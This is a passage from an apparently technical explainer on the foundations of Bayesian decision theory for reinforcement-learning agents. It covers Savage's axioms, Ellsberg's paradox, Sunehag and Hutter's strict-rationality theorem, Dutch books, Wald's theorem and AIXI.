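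The postulates don't require that number to be near 0.6. Another walker who sees the same sky might switch at 200 sequences and be just as consistent. According to *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, quite arbitrary probabilities are compatible with Savage's axioms.

Preferences given an event D yield conditional probabilities in the same way, and they follow the usual formula:

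P(E given D) = P(E and D) / P(D)

A Bayesian agent uses this rule to learn from evidence. But Savage's postulates concern the preferences the agent has now, before it knows whether D is true. They do not determine whether it will keep those preferences once it finds out.

### From probabilities to utilities

If the probability of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home amounts to a lottery that gives "wet" with probability 0.6 and "dry, hands free" with probability 0.4. Any act with finitely many consequences corresponds to a lottery in this way. Before applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage has to show that the agent cares only about the probability of each consequence and not about which event brings it.

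Let A and B be equally likely events that don't overlap, and take an act that gives x on A and y on B. Swapping x and y produces an equally good act. By P2, what happens outside A and B doesn't affect the comparison, so let both acts give y there. The first act is now a bet that gives x if A occurs and y otherwise, and the second is the same bet on B. The agent is indifferent between them because A and B are equally likely. Repeated swaps can turn any act with finitely many consequences into any other act that gives the same consequences with the same probabilities.

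The agent's preferences over acts are therefore preferences over lotteries. They satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so the utilities follow from it. Axiom P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences.

Savage's theorem is that preferences satisfy P1 to P7 exactly when they rank acts by expected utility, for some infinitely divisible probability and some bounded utility function. The preferences determine the probability uniquely and the utility function up to the choice of zero and unit.

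Utility must be bounded because otherwise some act would give a utility of at least 2 with probability 1/2, at least 4 with probability 1/4, at least 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected utility would be infinite. Improving one of its consequences would make the act strictly better but leave its expected utility infinite, so expected utility would wrongly rank the two versions as equal. Discounted returns are bounded if the rewards are bounded. The can robot's rewards lie between −3 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 its return lies between −30 and 10.

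### Adding up infinitely many events

Savage's probabilities are finitely additive. If a finite number of events don't overlap, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Most of modern probability theory also assumes countable additivity, which extends this rule to an infinite sequence of events. Savage left it out because he knew of no argument that a rational agent must satisfy it.

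Finite and countable additivity differ when an agent considers every positive whole number equally likely to be picked. Each number must have probability 0, because any larger probability would add up to more than 1 over enough numbers. Countable additivity rules out such beliefs because the total probability would then be 0 instead of 1, but finite additivity allows them.

These beliefs cause trouble when the agent learns one of two such numbers, chosen independently. If it learns the first, it becomes certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are not larger than the first. If it learns the second instead, it becomes certain that the first is larger. It knows this beforehand, so no initial probability that the second is larger can agree with both. Pawitan and Lee consider the loss of countable additivity serious for this kind of reason.

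Adding a further postulate, monotone continuity, to Savage's removes the problem by making the probability countably additive. Villegas stated a version for rankings of events in 1964, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later stated one for acts. Arrow's version concerns any sequence of events in which each is contained in the one before and no state belongs to all of them. If f is better than g, changing either act to any fixed consequence on an event far enough along the sequence must leave f better than g. The events "the number is above 10", "above 100", "above 1,000" and so on form such a sequence. Someone who considers all numbers equally likely gives each of these events probability 1, so changing f to something worse than g on any of them makes f worse than g, which violates the postulate. The question of countable additivity also arises for Sunehag and Hutter's agents.

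### Ellsberg's urn

Some people's bets seem to reveal no probabilities at all. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, discussed choices of this kind. In the best-known case, an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball. The table shows how many balls win each bet if b of them are black:

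| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Winning balls |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30 |
| II | black | b |
| III | red or yellow | 90 − b |
| IV | black or yellow | 60 |

Most people prefer I to II and IV to III, so both times they choose the bet whose chances they know. Preferring I to II requires

P(red) > P(black)

and preferring IV to III requires

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

which means that P(black) > P(red). No single probability fits both choices. A more curved utility function doesn't help, because all four bets have the same two possible consequences. The choices violate the sure-thing principle, since I and II pay the same on yellow, and so do III and IV.

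Uncertainty about the contents of the urn doesn't explain the pattern either. If the agent considers every number of black balls from 0 to 60 equally likely, the average is 30, so black has the same 1/3 probability as red. The agent should then be indifferent in both choices.

Ellsberg called the behaviour "deliberate and orderly". He tried the choices on well-known economists and statisticians. Pawitan and Lee report that Samuelson and Gerard Debreu obeyed the principle, Marschak violated it cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa tended to violate it but felt guilty. Savage had corrected his answer to Allais, but he was among those who knowingly kept their violation here. According to Ellsberg, many people in such situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates. Later theories represent this caution with a set of priors instead of a single prior.

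Pawitan and Lee describe a case in which the pattern costs the agent money. Suppose the agent values bet I at $33 and bet IV at $67, but values II at only $30 and III at only $65 because their chances are unknown. Someone can then buy II and III from the agent on the same draw for $95 and be certain to collect $100, because one of the two bets pays whatever colour is drawn. Pawitan and Lee conclude that the pattern is irrational for simultaneous bets on one draw, but not obviously irrational for single bets on separate draws.

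Even on one draw, the agent can avoid the loss by pricing II and III as a pair, since together they are worth exactly $100. The value of each bet then depends on which other bets the agent holds. This is manageable for two bets on an urn, but an agent making thousands of connected choices would have to track them all. An agent with a single probability and a utility linear in money can price each bet separately.

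### Is a consequence worth the same in every state?

Savage's method separates beliefs from tastes by assuming that a consequence is equally good in every state. But lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends describing consequences in more detail, such as "I drink lemonade in hot weather". This restores P3, but the agent must then have preferences over impossible acts, such as one that produces this consequence on a cold day.

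A deeper problem remains even if the agent satisfies all seven postulates. Suppose the walker's choices fit a 0.6 probability of rain and a utility function u that is the same in all weathers. They fit equally well if the probability of rain is only 3/7 and everything matters twice as much when it rains:

3/7 × 2u(consequence if rain) + 4/7 × u(consequence if no rain)

This is 10/7 times the original expected utility, so it ranks all acts in the same order. The walker considers rain more likely than not on the first description and less likely than not on the second. Savage's probability is unique only because his formula uses the same utility function in every state.

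Pawitan and Lee discuss a more extreme case, in which someone doesn't care what happens to their wealth after they die. This person is indifferent between all bets that pay out only then, so their death is a null event. Savage's formula gives it probability 0, even if they are quite sure that they will die.

With more information, we can recover beliefs in such cases. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes are combinations of a state and a consequence. For example, we can ask whether the walker would rather get $100 on a rainy day or on a dry one. The answers show how much consequences matter to the walker in different states. Together with the walker's ordinary choices, they determine the probability of every state in which the walker prefers some consequences to others.

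But nobody can choose the weather, so these preferences are hypothetical. Baccelli (2017) argues in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. This counts against Savage's hope of basing everything on what an agent would do. The problem is less serious in reinforcement learning, where the rewards are given and a reward of 1 at a particular step adds the same amount to the return in every state.

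### Are the probabilities beliefs?

Even if utility is the same in every state, the probability in Savage's formula may not be what the agent believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* attributes this objection to Zynda and to Meacham and Weisberg. An agent's preferences might satisfy the axioms while having little to do with its beliefs, or a different formula might describe its thinking better. For example, a walker might have degrees of belief of 0.36 for rain and 0.16 for no rain, and take the square root of each before weighing the consequences. This walker would make the same choices as one who believes 0.6 and 0.4, but the first walker's degrees of belief don't add up to 1, so they are not probabilities.

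Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised a related difficulty. A person who is indifferent between all consequences has no reason to prefer one bet to another, yet may still think that rain is more likely than snow. P5 excludes such people from the theorem, but it seems wrong to define belief in a way that implies they have no beliefs.

The usual reply is that beliefs and desires best explain why the agent's preferences fit the formula. This explanation is persuasive for a person who checks forecasts, talks about the chance of rain and changes plans when the forecast changes. It is weaker for a program that looks up each choice in a fixed table, because its choices might satisfy every postulate and yield a probability of 0.6 for rain even though the program never estimates the chance of rain.

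## Why do the strictest axioms make a reinforcement-learning agent Bayesian?

Savage derived both an agent's utilities and its probabilities from its choices. If a reinforcement-learning agent's rewards count as its utility, only its probabilities need to be derived. In 2011 Sunehag and Hutter proved that four short axioms are then enough to derive them. An agent that satisfies these axioms chooses as if it maximised expected reward under a single prior. Their 2015 article restates the axioms under the name "strict rationality".

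### Bets and the four axioms

Suppose an agent is about to observe one of m possible outcomes. A bet is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₘ), where xᵢ is the reward for accepting the bet if outcome i occurs. Rejecting a bet gives a reward of 0. With two outcomes, the bet (3, −1) gives a reward of 3 if the first occurs and −1 if the second occurs. The sum of two bets adds their rewards in each outcome, and −x is the other side of bet x, with the sign of every reward reversed.

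The agent may accept a bet, reject it, or be willing to do either. It is strictly rational if it satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent is willing to accept or to reject each bet, or both.
- Symmetry: the agent accepts x exactly when it rejects −x.
- Convexity: if the agent accepts x and y, it also accepts ax + by for all positive numbers a and b.
- Sure profits: if x pays more than zero in every outcome, the agent accepts x and does not reject it.

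These axioms are about single bets, but they also yield a preference relation. Let x be at least as good as y when the agent accepts x − y. Completeness and symmetry then ensure the agent can compare any two bets. Convexity makes the preferences transitive, because (x − y) + (y − z) = x − z.

An agent that accepts both of the bets (1, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1) breaks the axioms. By convexity it must accept their sum, (−0.5, −0.5), which loses 0.5 whatever happens. By symmetry it must then reject (0.5, 0.5), a sure profit. No probabilities justify accepting both bets, because each is worth taking only if the outcome it wins on has a probability of at least 0.6, and the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

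A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, somebody can make a Dutch book against any agent whose betting odds violate the probability axioms. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that if the odds obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss.

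### From accepted bets to a prior

Sunehag and Hutter's theorem is that a strictly rational agent has exactly one list of probabilities p₁, …, pₘ such that it accepts every bet for which

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₘxₘ > 0

and rejects every bet for which this sum is below 0. The sum is the bet's expected reward.

With two outcomes and the prior (0.3, 0.7), each bet is a point on a graph, with the reward for the first outcome on the horizontal axis and the reward for the second on the vertical axis. The bets with an expected reward of zero form a line through the origin and (7, −3). The agent accepts every bet above the line and rejects every bet below it. The bet (3, −1) lies above the line because its expected reward is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2, while (2, −1) lies below it because its expected reward is −0.1. An arrow from the origin to (0.3, 0.7) is perpendicular to the line, so the line's direction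 determines the prior.

The proof shows that the axioms always produce this picture. With three outcomes, the line becomes a plane, and with more, a hyperplane.

1. By convexity, the accepted bets form a convex cone. If the agent accepts a bet, it accepts every positive multiple of it, and if it accepts two bets, it accepts every bet on the straight line between them.
2. By symmetry, the rejected bets are the mirror image of this cone, with every x replaced by −x.
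3. The two cones can share only their edges. Suppose instead that some bet x were inside both, so that the agent accepted and rejected x and all bets close to it. Then −x would be inside both cones too. Adding x to the bets close to −x gives all the bets close to zero, so the agent would accept these. By scaling them up, it would accept every bet, including sure losses. But an agent that accepts a sure loss must reject a sure profit, which the fourth axiom forbids.
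4. A hyperplane separates any two convex regions whose interiors do not overlap. This is a form of the Hahn-Banach theorem. Both cones have their tip at the zero bet, so the hyperplane passes through it. By completeness, every bet is in at least one of the cones, so the accepted bets fill one side of the hyperplane and the rejected bets fill the other.
5. A hyperplane through the origin consists of the bets for which p₁x₁ + … + pₘxₘ = 0, for some numbers p₁, …, pₘ that are not all zero. These numbers form its normal vector, an arrow at right angles to it, which we can point towards the accepted side. None of them is negative. If p₁ were, a bet with a huge reward for outcome 1 and a tiny reward for every other outcome would lie on the rejected side despite being a sure profit. Dividing the numbers by their total makes them add up to 1, and they are then the agent's prior.

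The prior is unique, because a different list of probabilities would give a different hyperplane. An observer can find the prior by offering bets of the form (w, −1) and raising w until the agent accepts. The agent in the picture switches from rejecting to accepting at w = 7/3, so the first probability in its prior is 1/(1 + 7/3) = 0.3.

The axioms don't determine how the agent treats bets on the hyperplane itself. Sunehag and Hutter remark that the zero bet is the only one a strictly rational agent can be willing both to accept and to reject, but their axioms also allow this for other bets, such as (7, −3). An agent could use a second prior to break ties, much as an agent without the continuity axiom uses a second utility.

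Savage needed infinitely many states to determine exact probabilities, but two outcomes are enough here because the rewards can take any value. They provide the fine gradations that Savage got from long sequences of coin tosses. The geometry was also implicit in de Finetti's work, where the agent names a fair price for each bet. *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (Quaeghebeur, de Cooman and Hermans, 2012) shows that the bets this agent considers exactly fair form a separating hyperplane. For example, if a coin is fair, a ticket that pays 1 for heads has a fair price of 1/2, and buying it at that price is the bet (1/2, −1/2).

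### Deriving Bayes' rule

A Bayesian agent must also learn, so it needs probabilities for its next observation given its past ones. Sunehag and Hutter get these from bets that pay nothing if a given event does not occur.

Take two horse races, one between A and B and a later one between C and D. An agent that bets on both results together has a prior over four outcomes:

| | C wins | D wins | Total |
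|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B wins | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The totals apply to bets on a single race. Suppose a bet on the second race pays 1 if C wins and loses 2 if D wins. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the agent rejects it.

Suppose the agent gets the same offer after A has won. It can treat the offer as a bet on both races that pays nothing if B wins, and it already has a preference about that bet. The expected reward is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1, so it accepts. Dividing by 0.4, the probability that A wins, gives 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, which has the same sign. The agent therefore bets as though C now had a probability of 0.75, the usual conditional probability, 0.3/0.4.

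Exchanging the races gives P(A given C) = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Both products, 0.75 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.5, equal P(A and C) = 0.3. In general,

P(C given A) × P(A) = P(A given C) × P(C),

which is one way of writing Bayes' rule. The derivation needs P(A) to be above zero. Otherwise all bets that pay nothing unless A wins have an expected reward of zero, and the prior does not determine which ones the agent accepts.

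Like Savage's postulates, the four axioms don't force the agent to keep its preferences once it has learned the result. Sunehag and Hutter simply define the informed agent as one that does. An argument by the philosopher David Lewis is meant to close this gap. Suppose the agent plans to give C a probability of only 0.5 if A wins. Before the races, a bookmaker sells it three tickets at prices it considers fair:

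| Ticket | Price |
|---|---|
| Pays 1 if A and C both win | 0.30 |
| Pays 0.75 if B wins | 0.45 |
| Pays 0.25 if A wins | 0.10 |

The agent pays 0.85 in total. If B wins, it gets 0.75 back. If A wins, it gets 0.25 from the third ticket, and the bookmaker buys back the first ticket for 0.50, a price the agent by then considers fair. The agent loses 0.10 either way.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this strategy works only if the agent has settled in advance how it will depart from conditioning. If the agent simply changes its mind after the race, the bookmaker has no way to set the prices. The argument also requires that the agent will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive propositions. Sunehag and Hutter's setting easily meets this condition, since the agent receives exactly one observation-reward pair from a finite set at each step. A program's fixed update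 rule also determines in advance how it will depart from conditioning, so Lewis's argument applies to such a program better than to most people.

### When the action affects the outcome

Betting on a horse does not change which horse wins, but a reinforcement-learning agent's actions do affect what happens next. Sunehag and Hutter therefore treat each action as leading to an environment of its own, with its own outcome. If action 1 pays xᵢ in outcome i and action 2 pays yⱼ in outcome j, the agent prefers action 1 when it accepts a combined bet that pays xᵢ − yⱼ. The theorem then yields two lists of probabilities, p for the outcomes of action 1 and q for those of action 2. The agent prefers action 1 if

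p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … > q₁y₁ + q₂y₂ + …

and action 2 if the inequality goes the other way.

The can robot with a low battery and one step left faces such a choice. We assumed earlier that it knew the probabilities. But if its preferences between searching and waiting are consistent for all possible rewards, not just the actual ones, its choices reveal a probability of success for each action.

The combined bet is rather artificial. The robot can't both search and wait, so nobody will ever observe both outcomes and settle the bet. The impossible acts in Savage's theory are artificial in a similar way.

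To extend the result to many steps, Sunehag and Hutter treat a whole policy as one bet on the history it will produce. The agent then has a probability for each observation and reward after every history and action. Such a set of probabilities is itself an environment, though one that exists only in the agent's beliefs. An agent that gives environment ν₁ a weight of 0.6 and ν₂ a weight of 0.4, for instance, acts as if it were in the mixture

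ξ = 0.6ν₁ + 0.4ν₂

and chooses the policy with the highest value in ξ. One agent of this form is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed, which has a positive weight for every environment in a very large class.

### Infinitely many outcomes

If an agent has finitely many actions, observations and rewards, and lives for a fixed number of steps, it has finitely many possible histories, so the theorem above covers it. But an agent may consider infinitely many environments possible. A bet on which environment it is in is then an infinite list of rewards x₁, x₂, x₃, …, one for each environment. The separating hyperplane still corresponds to a rule for calculating expected rewards, but whether the probabilities are countably additive depends on which bets the agent must judge.

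If the rewards in every allowed bet shrink towards zero further along the list, the rule always has the form p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …, and the probabilities are countably additive. The proof needs the extra assumption that some accepted bet remains acceptable after any small enough change to its rewards. Without it, an agent could consider each outcome infinitely more important than the one before, and no probabilities would fit its choices.

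If all bounded bets are allowed, the axioms guarantee only finite additivity. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of an agent that judges a bet by its long-run average, the limit of (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n as n grows. A Banach limit extends this rule to bets whose average doesn't converge. The agent would accept a bet that loses a million in each of the first thousand outcomes and pays 1 in all the others, because the average tends to 1. Each outcome has probability 0. The agent needs a second rule for ties, since the bet (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) is a sure profit whose long-run average is zero.

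One way to rule out such agents is to require that the expected reward of a bet be the limit of the expected rewards of its truncated versions, which pay nothing after the first n outcomes. The thousand-outcome bet fails this test because its long-run average is 1, but every truncated version has a long-run average of 0. Sunehag and Hutter call an agent monotone if it makes the same decision about a bet as about all sufficiently long truncated versions of it, and they prove that a monotone agent's probabilities are countably additive. Their condition needs an exception for bets worth exactly zero, since the truncated versions of such a bet can alternate between slightly good and slightly bad.

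Allowing even more bets also restores countable additivity, but it rules out some countably additive priors. Suppose the rewards may grow along the list, provided that xₙ/n tends to zero. This includes all bounded bets and some unbounded ones. The expected reward is finite for all of these bets only if the probabilities shrink fast enough for p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + … to be finite.

There is also a Dutch book argument for countable additivity. Somebody who considers every positive whole number equally likely would give away, for each number, a ticket that pays $1 if that number is drawn, although one of these tickets is certain to win. But the loss is certain only if they give away infinitely many tickets, which nobody can do. De Finetti, like Savage, declined to make countable additivity a requirement of rationality.

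### Are the axioms reasonable?

Convexity assumes that rewards add up in value. Someone may be happy to stake $1 for an even chance of winning $3 but not $100,000 for an even chance of $300,000, although the second bet only multiplies the amounts by 100,000. Even when the stakes are small, someone may accept each of two bets but not both together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a man with $4 needs $2 for the bus. He would accept either of two $2 bets for the chance to win enough for a newspaper, but not both, since he might then have to walk home. He violates what *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the "Package Principle", the assumption that a fair price for two bets together is the sum of their separate fair prices.

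The usual reply is to state the bets in utilities instead of money. In reinforcement learning, the rewards already serve as utilities, since the agent's goal is to maximise their expected sum. This makes convexity easy to accept for an agent with that goal, but for the same reason the axiom can't independently justify the goal. A designer who wants the agent to be cautious about its total return has to build the caution into the rewards or give up the axiom.

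Miranda and Zaffalon (2022) drop linearity in *Nonlinear desirability theory*. An agent must still accept gains and avoid losses, but they replace convexity with any consistent rule for which other bets an agent must accept, given those it already accepts. Under the most lenient rule they discuss, accepting a bet commits the agent only to bets that pay at least as much in every outcome. An agent may then accept both (1, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1), because it never has to accept their sum. Another rule reproduces an agent with a prior and a curved utility function, and the framework can also accommodate Allais's choices. In general, however, an agent's beliefs can no longer be separated from its tastes, so it may have no identifiable prior.

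Another objection is that being open to a sure loss may do an agent no harm, since it can refuse to bet and most environments contain no bookmaker looking for inconsistencies. An agent that would take either side of (1, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1) might meet someone who offers it the profitable sides and win 0.5 for certain. Ramsey's answer was that such a person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered". Ramsey's argument seems the better defence of convexity, because the fault lies in how the agent evaluates its options, whether or not anybody exploits it.

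Symmetry requires the agent to buy and sell at the same price. If it won't pay 0.31 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, it must be willing to sell one at that price. Many people would do neither because they don't know enough about the weather, and they show the same caution with Ellsberg's urn. Symmetry also rules out gladly taking either side of a bet to see what happens. Such curiosity can be useful to an agent that learns only by acting, and Sunehag and Hutter's weak rationality drops half of the symmetry axiom to allow it.

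Sunehag and Hutter say that completeness describes the setting rather than making an assumption, but Quaeghebeur and colleagues let an agent leave bets unresolved. Suppose an agent has accepted only (3, −1) and (−1, 1). Accepting the first bet fits any probability of at least 0.25 for the first outcome, and accepting the second fits any probability up to 0.5. The agent must reject (0.5, −1), which would need a probability of at least 2/3. It can leave (2, −1) unresolved, because that bet has a positive expected value for some probabilities between 0.25 and 0.5 but not for others. *Conditioning and AGM-like belief change in the Desirability-Indifference framework* (2025) extends this freedom to more abstract options, including measurements on quantum systems.

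An agent with such a range of probabilities can still be forced to choose, and deciding case by case can lead to a loss in every outcome. For example, (1.5, −1) and (−1.8, 0.9) are each reasonable for some probability in the range, but together they lose 0.3 in the first outcome and 0.1 in the second. To satisfy all four axioms, the agent must coordinate its arbitrary decisions, which amounts to settling on a single prior. Completeness is therefore a substantive assumption when combined with the other axioms.

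It is also demanding, because the agent must have an opinion about every possible bet. In reinforcement learning, this means every possible assignment of rewards, whereas most agents have only one task. Sunehag and Hutter grant that an agent with one task may not need probabilities. For example, someone choosing between two equally good and equally priced pizza companies only has to judge which is more likely to deliver on time. The theorem applies to an agent that would choose consistently whatever the rewards were. A cleaning robot that has only ever been rewarded for collecting dust and penalized for falling down the stairs might not be such an agent.

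### Wald's theorem on undominated policies

The statistician Abraham Wald found another way to derive a prior, which requires no opinions about bets. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) studies rules for making decisions from data when the losses depend on an unknown parameter. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the rules are policies and the unknown parameter is the environment.

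One policy dominates another if its value is at least as high in every environment under consideration and strictly higher in at least one. Choosing a dominated policy seems hard to defend if a better one is no harder to find and run. A mixed policy picks one of several policies at random at the start and then follows it. If mixed policies are allowed and there are finitely many environments, Wald's theorem implies that every undominated policy is optimal for some prior.

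For example, suppose the can robot may be in either of two offices, and its policies have these values:

| Policy | Value in office 1 | Value in office 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always search | 10 | 0 |
| Always wait | 0 | 10 |
| Alternate | 4 | 4 |
| Look around first | 7 | 5 |

If "look around first" were not available, no single policy would dominate "alternate", but "alternate" would still not be optimal for any prior, because under every prior either searching or waiting has an expected value of at least 5. Allowing mixed policies removes this exception. Tossing a fair coin to choose between searching and waiting has a value of 5 in each office, so this mixed policy dominates "alternate".

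No policy, even a mixed one, dominates "Look around first". If p is the probability of office 1, looking around first has an expected value of 7p + 5(1 − p), compared with 10p for searching and 10(1 − p) for waiting, so it is optimal for every p between 5/12 and 5/8.

*Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2017) gives a proof by picture that can be restated for policies. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its values in the different environments. With mixed policies included, these points form a convex set. The points that would be better than a given undominated policy in every environment also form a convex set, and no available policy is among them. A hyperplane through the undominated policy therefore separates the two sets. Its normal vector can have no negative components, because the set of better points extends without limit in every upward direction. Scaled to add up to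 1, the components form a prior over environments, under which no available policy has a higher expected value than the undominated one. The hyperplane has the same role in Sunehag and Hutter's proof, but there it separates accepted bets from rejected ones.

If the number of unmixed policies is finite, one can choose a prior that gives every environment a positive probability. If it is infinite, some undominated policies may be optimal only for priors that give certain environments zero probability. Conversely, a policy that is optimal for a prior that gives every environment a positive probability is undominated, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher expected value. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* applies this idea to reinforcement learning, using the fact that a policy's value in a mixture of environments is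 the weighted average of its values in each.

Wald's theorem assumes much less about the agent than Sunehag and Hutter's axioms do. The agent needs no preferences about other rewards, and it may have found its policy by trial and error. But the conclusion is also weaker. The policy of the robot that looks around first is optimal under a range of priors, and the theorem doesn't imply that the robot would act on the same prior if its rewards changed. An undominated policy can also do worse than a dominated one in some environments. In office 2, for example, the dominated policy "alternate" earns 4, while the undominated policy "always search" earns nothing. If we can also choose which environments to consider, being optimal for some prior can be a very weak requirement, because every deterministic policy with a finite horizon is optimal for some mixture of environments, according to *Nonparametric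 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

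## How can a whole lifetime be treated as one decision?

To apply their axioms to an agent that makes one choice after another, Sunehag and Hutter treat its whole policy as a single choice, which the agent makes at the start and then only has to carry out. Game theorists call this the normal form of a series of decisions. Whether the agent would later stick to its policy is a separate question.

### One choice between policies

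Suppose the can robot has two steps left. At each step it can search or wait, and after the first step its battery reads either high or low. A plan specifies the first action, the second action if the battery reads high, and the second action if it reads low. One plan is "search, then search again if the battery reads high and wait if it reads low". Each of the three actions has two options, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans.

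A plan can lead to several histories. Number all the possible histories 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let xᵢ be the return of history i. If the agent thinks that policy π would produce history i with probability pᵢ(π), the value of the policy is

V(π) = p₁(π)x₁ + p₂(π)x₂ + …

A policy's expected return is the expected payoff of a bet on which history will occur. Each history has the same return under every policy, so the choice of policy changes only the probabilities. In a horse race, by contrast, the choice of bet changes the payoffs but not each horse's probability of winning.

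The number of plans grows quickly with the number of steps. A three-step plan specifies seven actions (one for the first step, two for the second and four for the third), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible plans. A ten-step plan specifies 1,023 actions, so there are 2¹⁰²³ possible plans, a number with 308 digits.

These counts leave out instructions for situations the plan rules out, such as what to do after waiting if the plan begins with a search. If we included them, there would be 32 policies for two steps instead of 8. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) takes it as an axiom that an agent is indifferent between two policies that generate the same course of events from the start, so these extra instructions don't affect its preferences.

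An agent with a single prior can work backwards, as in the calculation of returns, instead of comparing the plans one by one. It first finds the best tenth action for every history of nine steps, then the best ninth action given those tenth actions, and so on. With two actions and two observations, this takes 349,525 decisions, one for each history, which is easy for a computer. But each extra step multiplies the work by about four, so a plan for thirty steps requires almost 4 × 10¹⁷ decisions.

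### AIXI

The probabilities pᵢ(π) come from the agent's prior, which gives the environments ν₁, ν₂, … the weights w₁, w₂, …. If V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in environment ν, a strictly rational agent's policy is

π* = arg max [w₁V(π, ν₁) + w₂V(π, ν₂) + …],

where "arg max" stands for the policy that makes the sum as large as possible. The axioms leave the weights open.

AIXI is the agent of this form whose prior covers every environment that a computer program could generate. Its usual weights are

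w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for environment ν. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. This is a form of Occam's razor, because simpler environments start out with more weight. As AIXI gains experience, environments that predicted its observations well gain weight and environments that contradict them drop out.

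AIXI is a mathematical definition, not a working program. No algorithm can calculate K(ν) for every environment, and an agent that already had the weights would still face the enormous planning problem described above. In the theory, AIXI shows what the strict axioms would require of an agent with unlimited computing power and almost no initial knowledge.

### Policies as Savage's acts

Savage's states must not depend on what the agent does. For an agent whose actions change the world, whole environments can serve as the states. Suppose the robot has one step left, and either action brings a can or nothing. There are four deterministic environments:

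| Policy | Both actions work | Only searching works | Only waiting works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | can | can | nothing | nothing |
| Wait | can | nothing | can | nothing |

The robot's action affects whether it gets a can but not which column is true, since each column already specifies how the world would respond to either action. A policy therefore assigns a consequence to each state, as Savage's acts do. If chance also plays a part, the state can specify how every chance event would turn out. Sunehag and Hutter instead represent each policy by a list of values, one for each environment, and treat that list as the bet.

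A drawback of this solution is that Savage's theorem requires the robot to rank all 16 ways to assign "can" or "nothing" to the four columns, although the robot can perform only two of them. One of the other 14, for example, would bring a can only if searching and waiting would both have failed.

The gap between the number of acts and the number of plans the robot could follow widens with every step. Over two steps, an environment specifies a result for each of the two possible first actions and each of the four possible pairs of actions, so there are 2⁶ = 64 environments. Each act assigns one of four pairs of results to each environment, so there are 4⁶⁴ acts (about 3 × 10³⁸), of which only 8 are plans the robot could follow.

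Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, point out that if the states allow for all possible causal relationships, an agent can never actually compare the vast majority of pairs of acts. They conclude that giving up completeness is a smaller sacrifice than economists often assume. The same difficulty affects Sunehag and Hutter's theorem, since many of the bets their agent must judge are lists of values that no policy can achieve.

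Pitis tries to bring the hypothetical choices closer to ones that someone might actually face. In Pitis's framework, the agent ranks "prospects", each of which is a starting state together with a policy. A running agent chooses only between policies from its current state, so it never has to compare prospects with different starting states. Its designer comes closer to making that comparison, because the designer can set the agent's internal state, including its beliefs about the past, to anything, and may be unsure which hardware setting corresponds to which past. Pitis compares this position to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose before they know who they will be.

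Even so, Pitis does not require preferences about impossible histories. It makes no sense, for example, for a chess program to have a preference about endlessly moving a pawn to the same square. Earlier economists assumed that every sequence of events has a utility within fixed bounds, and deduced that a discount factor can never exceed 1. Pitis's agent need not evaluate impossible sequences, so its discount factor can exceed 1 at some steps, provided that later rewards shrink in the long run.

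An agent that already calculates expected returns can easily rank impossible acts with the same formula. But its preferences come from the formula, so the theorem gives it no independent reason to adopt the formula. The theorem is more informative about an agent that had consistent preferences before it had the formula, and such an agent is unlikely to have formed 3 × 10³⁸ preferences.

Savage seems to have had mixed feelings about applying the theory to a whole lifetime. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, report that he wrote, half caricaturing the argument, that an act is a strategy one adopts once and for all before birth. He also contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, he considered the theory valid only in "small worlds", where one can always look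 before leaping. Choosing a policy for life requires considering every future decision in advance.

Treating a whole lifetime as one decision also means choosing a prior without any evidence. Gilboa and colleagues argue that if a state specifies everything relevant, it also specifies what the agent will learn, so any information that might help the agent choose a prior is already part of the states. The prior has to describe what the agent believed before it had that information. AIXI's weights are one way to choose such a prior, because they depend on program length rather than experience, though Sunehag and Hutter accept that no such choice can be fully objective.

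### Why a long-lived agent explores

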